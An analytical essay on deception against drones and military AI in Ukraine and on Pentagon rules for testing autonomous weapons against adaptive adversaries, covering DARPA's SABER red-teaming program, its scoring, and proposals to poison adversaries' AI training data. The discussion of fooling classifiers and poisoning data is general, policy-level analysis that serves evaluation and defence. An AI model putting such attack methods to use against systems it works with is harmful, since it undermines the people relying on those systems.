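On the night of January 5, 2025, Maurin's unit near Pokrovsk did not know whether Ukrainian forces still held a trench that its men were due to occupy the next day. Because the unit knew the Russians were listening to its radios, Maurin called the command center and pretended to be in the trench and in need of help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, and checking the trench, so the Ukrainians learned who held it.

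The unit later used the same trick to cover withdrawals, pretending to hold ground while it evacuated survivors from elsewhere. These deceptions worked on Russian soldiers, who heard the call, believed it enough to check, and gave themselves away by doing so. An automated system that logged the position of every transmitter would have had a different weakness, because it would have registered a radio call from the command post, wherever the caller claimed to be.

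Listeners can't easily protect themselves by ignoring suspicious calls, since some calls for help are real. If a drone was available, checking with it instead of on foot would have put them at less risk.

### Sheets, false trees and fog

Sometimes the simplest response to a drone is to block its camera's view. In June 2025 Russian troops hung a plastic sheet across the entrance to a shelter full of vehicles. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drone cuts through Russian camouflage* describes how a Ukrainian pilot steered an FPV drone through a narrow gap beside the sheet and hit an engineering truck inside. The brigade that released video of the attack had little reason to publish attempts in which a sheet hid a truck.

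Russian units also disguised antennas as trees and logs. Khomenko's *Russian Forces Deploy Artificial Trees to Mask Antennas From Ukrainian Drones* credits the discovery to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who described the disguises in March 2026. The number of antennas the disguises have saved is unknown. A fake tree can hide an antenna's shape from a camera, but the antenna still has to transmit, so Ukrainian forces could look for the signal instead.

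A senior Ukrainian officer estimated that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could infiltrate Pokrovsk when rain or fog hampered Ukrainian drones, compared with at most 10 in fair weather. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* cites the estimate but does not treat the weather as decisive. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine dominates with drones* describes fog as an opportunity that Russian commanders wait for.

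Fog is a natural change that causes an ordinary distribution shift. But the commanders choose to attack on the days when drone visibility is worst. If fog covers the city one day in ten, a drone force could report good visibility 90 percent of the time and still be nearly blind during most assaults. Averaging over days would hide the problem, much as averaging over intruders hid the detector's weakness against people who crawl.

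### How long does one round take?

New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) lists a faster "adaptation battle" among the trends changing military deception. Actual cycle lengths are harder to find, so the intervals below for the Hornet and the striped trucks are the differences between publication dates.

| What appeared first (2026) | What followed | Days between reports |
|---|---|---|
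| Footage of a Hornet with automated targeting, April 13 | A striped truck, May 30 | 47 |
| The same footage | Gun-truck escorts, June 11 | 59 |
| A striped truck, May 30 | A second, swirling pattern, June 1 | 2 |
| A striped truck, May 30 | Brave1 says that Ukrainian developers are adapting, June 4 | 5 |

None of these is a measured response time. Russian troops may have encountered Hornets before April 13 and may have painted their trucks before anyone photographed them. If they began working on a response during the experimental flights of late 2025, it took them about half a year. The last row gives only the date of a general statement that developers were adapting. Brave1 did not announce that any drone could now recognize striped trucks.

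Even so, with a gap of only two days, the second pattern must have been ready, or nearly ready, when the first became public. Designing new patterns therefore apparently doesn't delay the Russians much. Repainting a fleet of trucks probably takes much longer.

The slowest step in retraining may be collecting the thousands of pictures that Humphreys thinks a classifier would need. Drone video produces images quickly, but most of them are nearly the same. One minute at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 frames, but if they all show one truck on one road in the same light, the model learns far less from them than it would from 1,800 separate sightings.

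The training run is probably quick, since updating a small detector on a few thousand pictures typically takes hours on a single graphics processor. Somebody then has to test the new model, including on civilian vehicles, and load it onto the drones. Loading is easier with the Hornet because each drone flies only once, and new ones can leave the factory with the new software. Drones already in storage near the front still need an update.

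The comparison that matters is between the time *R* that Ukraine needs to retrain and update its drones and the time *P* for which Russia keeps the same paint. If every new pattern fools the old model completely, then the share of time during which the drones face paint they can't recognize is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{R}{P}\right)$$

If an update takes two weeks, the paint would work a quarter of the time with a new pattern every eight weeks, and all the time with a new pattern every two weeks. No public figures exist for either interval in the real war, and the calculation overstates the paint's effectiveness by assuming that each new pattern works completely until the update.

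Newdick notes that developers can train algorithms quickly in a digital environment, so they might also escape the cycle by rendering trucks in many imaginary paint schemes and teaching the model to rely on something other than color. It is unclear whether this would work against every pattern. More varied training data had mixed results in Zheng and colleagues' tests of defenses against patches. Moore worried that programmers could spend enormous effort on one pattern and gain very little against the next.

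### Short-lived tricks and cheap ones

Humphreys told RFE/RL that any specific paint job would have "a brief shelf life". This is persuasive for stripes, because the more a pattern differs from everything in the old training data, the more it will help a model recognize the truck after retraining on new data.

Other analysts expect AI to help the deceiver. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) called the film *WarGames* more prescient than most 20th-century predictions about AI and war. In the film, a computer fills the screens of an American command center with Soviet missiles that don't exist. A more recent RAND report describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate swarms of autonomous decoys to hide an army from the enemy's sensors (ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*). More modestly, Marijan told France 24 that in a war of attrition,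 an inexpensive trick is worthwhile if it wastes the other side's resources and forces it to adapt.

Maurin's October 2026 article makes the most developed case for deception on a battlefield full of drones. Maurin argues that concealment alone no longer protects moving troops because there are too many sensors. Since they can't avoid being seen, they should give the enemy false things to see, timed to fit their real movements. The enemy will then either draw the wrong conclusion or be unable to tell what matters.

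Maurin argues that planners should aim deception at the whole chain that turns sensor data into decisions, including the software that classifies targets, and at the chain's speed. A dummy that the enemy eventually rejects may still have taken up an analyst's attention or a classifier's processing time. Maurin judges a deception by its "profitability", meaning that the enemy should spend more to engage the decoy than the deceiver spent on it, and that the deception should give the deceiver freedom to act.

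Maurin also wants one deception plan from the smallest unit up to the corps, so that a platoon's false radio call supports what its superiors are trying to make the enemy believe. This goes beyond Turner Shaw's article in Small Wars Journal (2026), which argued for making deception a routine skill of small units. Maurin agrees with Shaw that hiding is no longer enough, but Shaw's proposal leaves open how the deceptions of separate platoons would fit together, and two units that improvise could easily contradict each other.

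Maurin's main evidence about cost comes from Russia's decoy drones. They carry a lens that reflects radar strongly, which makes them look enough like an armed Shahed that Ukraine has to treat them as a threat. They cost less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Let *c* be the cost of a decoy, *k* the cost of an interceptor, and *p* the chance that the defender fires one. The decoy passes the first part of Maurin's test when

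$$p\,k > c$$

With a $500,000 interceptor and a $10,000 decoy, this holds if the defender fires at more than one decoy in fifty.

Ukraine undid much of this advantage by developing cheap interceptor drones such as the $2,500 Sting, without getting better at recognizing decoys. If Ukraine uses fewer than four Stings to bring down a $10,000 decoy, Russia loses more money than Ukraine. The decoy can still be worthwhile on Maurin's second criterion if it occupies defenders while an armed drone gets past. Ukraine also began making its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defenses.

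Maurin says a fake may fool an AI system during a "window of first exposure", and that a system trained on confirmed fakes may then label them correctly, but that neither outcome is automatic. He describes the effect on classifiers as a hypothesis. His company, Fog Defence, sells decoys that imitate tactical signals, so he would benefit if armies accepted his argument, but he has been more open about the gap in his evidence than he needed to be.

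The claim that fakes use up a classifier's processing seems weak, because rejecting one more image takes very little computation. It is much stronger when a person has to confirm each target. If an operator needs 15 seconds to judge each object the software flags, and nine dummies come up before the one real truck, the operator gets to the truck after 135 seconds. In that time, a truck moving at 60 km/h travels 2.25 km. A classifier retrained to reject the dummies would remove this delay until the enemy supplied a new kind.

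Humphreys and Maurin both expect a new trick to work at first and to fail once the other side has trained on it. They differ in emphasis, and which forecast is better depends on the resources each side must use. Paint and retraining are both cheap, so stripes probably offer a temporary advantage. A false target is more useful if checking it takes up an operator, a missile or a drone every time. Evidence from the air war supports this point about false targets, but there is still no evidence that it also holds for automated targeting on the ground.

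### Which problems could retraining solve?

The responses fall into three groups according to what the deceiver exploits. Some cases partly fit more than one group, so the table lists each under the one it fits best.

| What the deceiver exploits | Cases | What would help the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar appearance (novelty) | Striped trucks, tires on bombers | Retraining, or a sensor that the change doesn't affect |
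| A lasting limit of the sensor | Fog, a sheet across a shelter, decoy drones that match a Shahed on radar | A different kind of sensor, a different viewpoint, cheaper interceptors |
| A person's judgment | The false radio call, soldiers playing dead, a dummy launcher near a hidden one | Checking before acting, without giving anything away |
| Uncertain | Mannequins posing as fire teams | Thermal cameras or software that looks for movement, if the target is an algorithm |

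Stripes are the best example of a new tactic that retraining should counter, but no public source documents a drone that missed striped trucks and then found them after retraining. The tires are a slightly different case, because a missile that compares its view with a stored picture may need a new picture rather than a new model.

Retraining a model on radar data won't help it tell a decoy drone from a Shahed when both produce the same radar return. Boult and colleagues call this kind of case imperceptible novelty. Ukraine has known about the decoys since 2024 but still has to decide whether to shoot at each one.

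Better software might counter the plastic sheet more effectively than the sheet's place in the table suggests. A detector that looks only for trucks finds nothing there. The pilot couldn't see a truck from outside either, but presumably reasoned that a sheet hung across a shelter must be hiding something.

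## Written requirements and enemy-style testing, 2012 to 2026

Ukrainian drone developers can learn from last week's strikes whether a classifier works against the enemy's latest disguise. The Pentagon has to approve a weapon before using it, when the enemy may not have seen it yet. Since 2012, its directive on autonomous weapons has required testing against an enemy who adapts. How a test should represent that enemy is still disputed.

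### Five added words

The Department of Defense required in 2012 that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, and in 2023 it added "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The new phrase makes the requirement more specific, because testers now have to consider how an enemy would counter the weapon. It also seems to limit the requirement, since testers can leave out countermeasures that no real enemy could carry out. Hiding under a cardboard box is clearly practicable, but a pattern that an attacker can design only with a copy of the weapon's software is a harder case. The department defined neither "adaptive adversaries" nor "countermeasures" in the 2023 glossary, so test planners have to decide which countermeasures count.

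The directive already covered deception before 2023. Its 2012 definition of a failure, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes, followed by "other enemy countermeasures or actions, or unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The 2023 version repeats this. The Pentagon's test policy therefore lists enemy countermeasures and unanticipated situations separately, while DARPA's novelty program grouped many cases of both under one heading.

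Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite expanded the policy from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits on autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the policy, called the changes relatively minor. That seems about right for the clause on adversaries. The drafters probably didn't intend two standards, but the policy paragraph uses the softer "sufficient confidence" that Scharre noted for CNAS, while the 2023 section on testing still uses "ensure" and omits the phrase about countermeasures.

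The clause matters most when an enemy hides. A drone that flies past a disguised truck has failed to function as anticipated against an enemy's countermeasure, so the clause covers it. The directive also requires designers to minimize failures, but the glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements, in which a weapon attacks something its operators did not intend to attack. That requirement doesn't cover the drone, because it hasn't attacked anything.

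### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the order as part of a push to speed up military use of AI. Apparently no new version had become public by early December, which would leave the 2023 wording as the latest.

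*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the annual review the directive's first fixed revision cycle. This slightly overstates the change, because the Pentagon already had to reissue, cancel or recertify the 2012 version within five years. The annual review is more frequent, but a year is still long compared with the weeks between reports of new drones and new disguises in Ukraine.

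Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the pace. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". He was worried that an enemy might deliberately cause accidents. American forces overseas need other countries' permission to use bases and airspace. If an autonomous weapon killed a host country's civilians, that country might withdraw its permission, so an adversary has a reason to manipulate the weapon into killing them. According to his office, Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon has assessed such efforts.

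In Gallego's scenario, the deceiver wants the weapon to hit something the United States cares about. Deceivers in Ukraine have different aims. A soldier plays dead so that the drone will leave him alone, and a dummy launcher draws fire onto something worthless. A test that counts only missed targets and wasted shots would not measure the risk in Gallego's scenario.

Officials may also be able to skip some tests. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The directive's own waiver, for urgent military need, covers only the approval of weapons by senior officials, not the clause on adaptive adversaries. That clause is department policy, so the board could presumably waive it wherever no law requires the same test. The War on the Rocks article considers removing such barriers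 long overdue, but raises the question of whether the department can evaluate AI before deploying it.

### SABER, a standing enemy for AI systems

DARPA is trying to build that capacity through its SABER program. At a briefing on March 12, 2025, the program's manager, Bastian, told prospective bidders that the United States was using AI on the battlefield without knowing the security risks, because nobody was testing complete AI systems by attacking them in the settings where soldiers would use them.

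Bastian compared AI with ordinary cybersecurity, for which the Pentagon has a six-step procedure. The procedure begins with security requirements and ends with an adversarial assessment, in which testers behave like an enemy. For AI, Bastian showed only rough versions of the first three steps. The Pentagon also lacked guidelines for certifying AI red teams, a proving ground for them and adequate tools.

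SABER is meant to create a model red team that keeps adding new methods as researchers develop them. The team combines physical methods, attacks on the AI model, cyberattacks and electronic warfare (jamming and other uses of radio signals against an enemy). According to Bastian, no earlier work had combined all four, and most academic studies ignored attacks that someone could carry out physically. Combining them matters because a camera, a classifier and a radio link may each pass a separate test and still fail together. SABER covers only attacks that affect what the AI does, so it excludes shutting down a vehicle's computer by ordinary hacking.

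"Blue" teams supply existing AI systems and help run the experiments. An industry team selects and integrates tools for attacking those systems. A government team, which can draw on national laboratories, research centers and military operators, develops new methods and measures the damage. This is a large change from GARD, which relied on published attacks. Bastian also wants a software agent that recommends attack tools based on a description of the target system.

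The program has two exercises. In the first, a ground vehicle drives itself across terrain to a goal while the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, a drone with AI carries out a reconnaissance or strike mission while the red team tries to make the mission fail. Bastian chose two systems with different viewpoints, sensors and kinds of movement so that the lessons might apply to other systems. Both use discriminative AI, which sorts what it senses into categories. Neither exercise includes AI that writes text or proposes plans.

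### How SABER keeps score

SABER's main measure is the effectiveness of the red team:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a low *P* means a damaging attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to a common range. The weights *θ*, which add up to one, set how much each of these matters. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The first experiment sets a baseline, and the later ones should raise *R* above it by 10, 20 and 40 percent.

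Including time and cost is sensible, because an attack that takes a year and a laboratory may not be practicable in war. But it makes the score hard to interpret. Suppose the three weights are equal, and an attack slows a vehicle from 20 km/h to 16, so *P* is 0.8. If *T* is 0.7 and *C* is 0.6, the weighted average is 0.7 and *R* is about 1.43. Now suppose the team learns to produce the same attack faster and more cheaply, with *T* at 0.4 and *C* at 0.3. The average falls to 0.5 and *R* rises to 2, an increase of 40 percent. The team has met its final target, and the vehicle still drives at 16 km/h. (These numbers are invented.)

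The briefing also mistakenly gives the mission failure rate as the drone exercise's measure of performance under attack. That would lower the red team's score whenever an attack worked, so DARPA presumably means the success rate.

*R* measures the red team's performance rather than the weapon's. Bastian calls 1/*R* a proxy for operational security risk, but 1/*R* gets smaller as attacks get stronger, so the proxy makes sense only if "risk" means the weaknesses a poor red team would miss. An official deciding whether to field the drone would learn more from seeing *P*, *T* and *C* separately.

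Bastian's schedule covers 24 months, including three for preparation and three at the end to compile results and estimate the risks. If the work began in the autumn of 2025, the drone exercise would be in its early months in December 2026, and the final estimates would come in late 2027. The percentages in the briefing are goals that DARPA set in advance, so they are not evidence that the method works.

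### Which deception should testers worry about?

In the same briefing, Bastian acknowledged that adversarial AI attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The attacks may be too difficult, or hardly anyone may have tried them. Bastian evidently leans toward the second explanation, since SABER is meant to find out.

RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examined attacks designed to hide objects from military AI and found many of them infeasible to design and carry out. The attacker would need to know too much about the system or would have no practical way to deliver the attack. Older ways of hiding objects could be cheaper, more practical and often more effective. RAND concluded that such attacks posed less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implied.

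RAND's finding fits the later evidence fairly well. Printed patches lose much of their effect with distance, and the Marines who beat DARPA's detector used a box and a tree. But the finding concerns only one kind of attack, so it doesn't mean that deception as a whole is less dangerous. Testers still have to account for camouflage nets if an enemy can hide a truck more cheaply with one than with a computed pattern.

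The finding may also be getting out of date. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone can study its software and fill in some of the missing knowledge. AI systems have also become much better at finding weaknesses in software and designing attacks on models, so an attacker in 2026 needs less expertise than one in 2022. Placing the pattern where the camera will see it, at a suitable size and angle, remains a problem.

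*The Data Is the Target* (Probasco and Bresnick, 2026) argues that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes it possible to use data corruption as a military strategy. The article discusses decision-support systems, which help commanders and staff decide what to do. The U.S. military used one such system, the Maven Smart System, for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict. Russia, China and Israel are also adopting decision-support systems.

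An enemy can poison a model's training data or corrupt the records it uses once deployed. Corrupting those records can leave the model unchanged, as a false report about a school would have done with the HYDRA planner.

Bastian's diagram of a vulnerable system includes its training data and its data feeds, so SABER's description of the problem overlaps with Probasco's. But the two exercises measure only how far an attack degrades one vehicle's perception, whereas a decision-support system can spread a false record to many units at once. Testing for that would require a different exercise, in which commanders make decisions from partly false information and testers note which decisions change.

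Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports a third problem. Special operations leaders warn that the information environment has become "much less transparent" and that AI will make it worse. Improving a drone's classifier would not prevent this kind of deception, because the victim may be a person. For example, a government that believed a fabricated attack was real might retaliate, which could lead to a larger war.

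These warnings concern different systems, so they don't really contradict each other. For a weapon that finds targets with a camera, however, RAND's argument suggests that testers should begin with cheap deceptions that need no knowledge of the algorithm. These are also the best documented in war, as Russia's decoy drones show. A team that spends its first nine months computing patterns could miss the method an enemy would try first.

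### Planning to deceive

American planners also intend to use deception. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's new concept of operations. One advantage of uncrewed decoys is that the enemy can shoot at them without killing anyone.

*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at West Point, argues that the United States should covertly poison the datasets behind its adversaries' military AI. This is one contributor's proposal, not Pentagon policy, but it describes the same strategy that Probasco and Bresnick treat as a danger.

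The clause on adaptive adversaries is 14 years older than the Army's concept, so the requirement probably didn't originate in the Army's own plans to deceive. Decades of jamming and decoys were reason enough to write it. But the plans make the requirement harder to dismiss, because an army that intends to use its own drones to deceive can't reasonably assume that other armies will do less.

An army that builds decoys to fool foreign sensors can also test its own classifiers against them, and the people who design the decoys already think like deceivers. Secrecy is the likely obstacle. A good deception stops working when the enemy learns of it, so the unit that owns one has a reason to keep it out of a large test program. The testers would then have only the decoys that units were willing to reveal.

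### What a test can certify

A test supports a precise claim as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose a weapon fails in a share *p* of encounters. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A system with a failure rate *p* of 5 percent has about a 4.6 percent chance of getting through 60 independent trials without a failure. After 60 trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 5 percent. As a rule of thumb, they need about 3/*p* trials without a failure to show with that confidence that the rate is below *p*.

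That confidence applies only to the kinds of encounters tested. If the enemy finds a disguise that always works and uses it in 40 percent of encounters, the weapon will fail at least 40 percent of the time. More trials of the same kind wouldn't have prevented this. Even the independent test set in the 2024 test manual has this limit, because its examples don't change in response to the system.

Red-teaming can estimate the most time and money an enemy would need to defeat a weapon, but not the least. If a red team defeats a drone in three weeks with $20,000 worth of equipment, an enemy with similar skills and access should need no more than about that. If the team fails for nine months, an enemy with a better idea may still succeed sooner. SABER's blue teams give the attackers access to their systems, so an enemy who has never had access to one may need more time or money than the red team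 did.

The directive requires officials to verify, before fielding, that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, input data and use. After fielding, the responsible service has to identify changes that call for more testing. This is a sound principle, but monitoring depends on noticing failures, and if a drone fails to detect a striped truck, its log will have no entry for the truck.

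The rules for senior approval also have a gap. A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or the "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those in the earlier approval. If the enemy changes its methods and the weapon stays the same, the text calls for monitoring and perhaps more tests, but it doesn't clearly call for a new review. If the developers then rewrite the algorithm in response, their change may need approval before formal development and again before fielding. Routine retraining would probably stay within the original approval, and weapons that attack only targets a person has selected don't need this review.

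### What the remedies cost

Continuous red-teaming is the most direct answer to an enemy who keeps changing, but it is slow and labor-intensive. At SABER's pace of nine months per system, one team would examine four systems in three years. By the time it returned to the first, the enemy and the software would both have changed. More teams would help, but they need people who understand machine learning, radio and tactics, and a place to practice. Their reports would also be valuable to an enemy, since each explains how to beat an American weapon. Bastian's plan for software that recommends attacks could make the work faster, but it might also make red teams more alike if they all start from the same recommendations.

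The directive already requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", though it sets no number of days. It also requires testing after each change to make sure that the update hasn't damaged critical safety features. This testing slows updates. To show with 95 percent confidence that a new model flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in a thousand, testers must run it on about 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles without a false alarm. If they reuse the same pictures for every update, developers will gradually fit the model to them, so some of the pictures have to be new each time. Skipping this work would let developers counter a new disguise sooner, but at the risk of attacks on civilians.

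Frequent updates also give the enemy another way to attack the AI. If a force retrains its drones every week on images from the front, an enemy can stage scenes to appear in those images, as Dayton imagined insurgents staging bombings to mislead a jammer crew. The force has to check where the new images came from, which also takes time.

A deceiver has to do more work to fool several kinds of sensor, but the benefit depends on how the weapon combines them. Suppose a weapon has an ordinary camera and a thermal camera that make mistakes independently. The table uses invented figures for the chance that the weapon reports a target.

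| Object | Ordinary camera alone | Thermal camera alone | Both must agree | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A painted truck | 40% | 90% | 36% | 94% |
| A dummy with a weak heat source | 80% | 30% | 24% | 86% |

If both cameras must agree, the weapon rejects most dummies but misses nearly two-thirds of the painted trucks, which is worse than using the thermal camera alone. If either camera is enough, it finds almost every truck but also attacks most of the dummies. Adding a sensor doesn't remove the trade-off between missing real targets and accepting false ones, although weighing the two signals well can do better than either simple rule. An enemy can also break the assumption that the cameras' errors are independent by building a dummy that looks right and gives off the right amount of heat. In GARD's simulated overhead images, a depth sensor provided little protection once the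 attacker targeted both sensors. Each added sensor is also a significant expense on a cheap drone that flies only once.

Human review can catch things no training set contained. The directive provides for this by requiring a weapon that can't complete an attack within its commander's limits to break off or get input from an operator. The clause on adaptive adversaries covers training and tactics as well as the machine, so a crew that has learned to recognize dummies counts toward the "sufficient confidence" the Pentagon requires.

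Dummy targets take up the operator's time. If a system flags 200 objects an hour and the operator needs 15 seconds to check each one, the checks take 50 minutes of every hour. An enemy who puts out enough dummies to double the number of flags creates 100 minutes of work per hour. The force then needs a second operator, or the first has to approve targets without checking them properly. A test with a rested operator and a handful of targets would not reveal this problem, so the red team should be free to choose the number of dummies.
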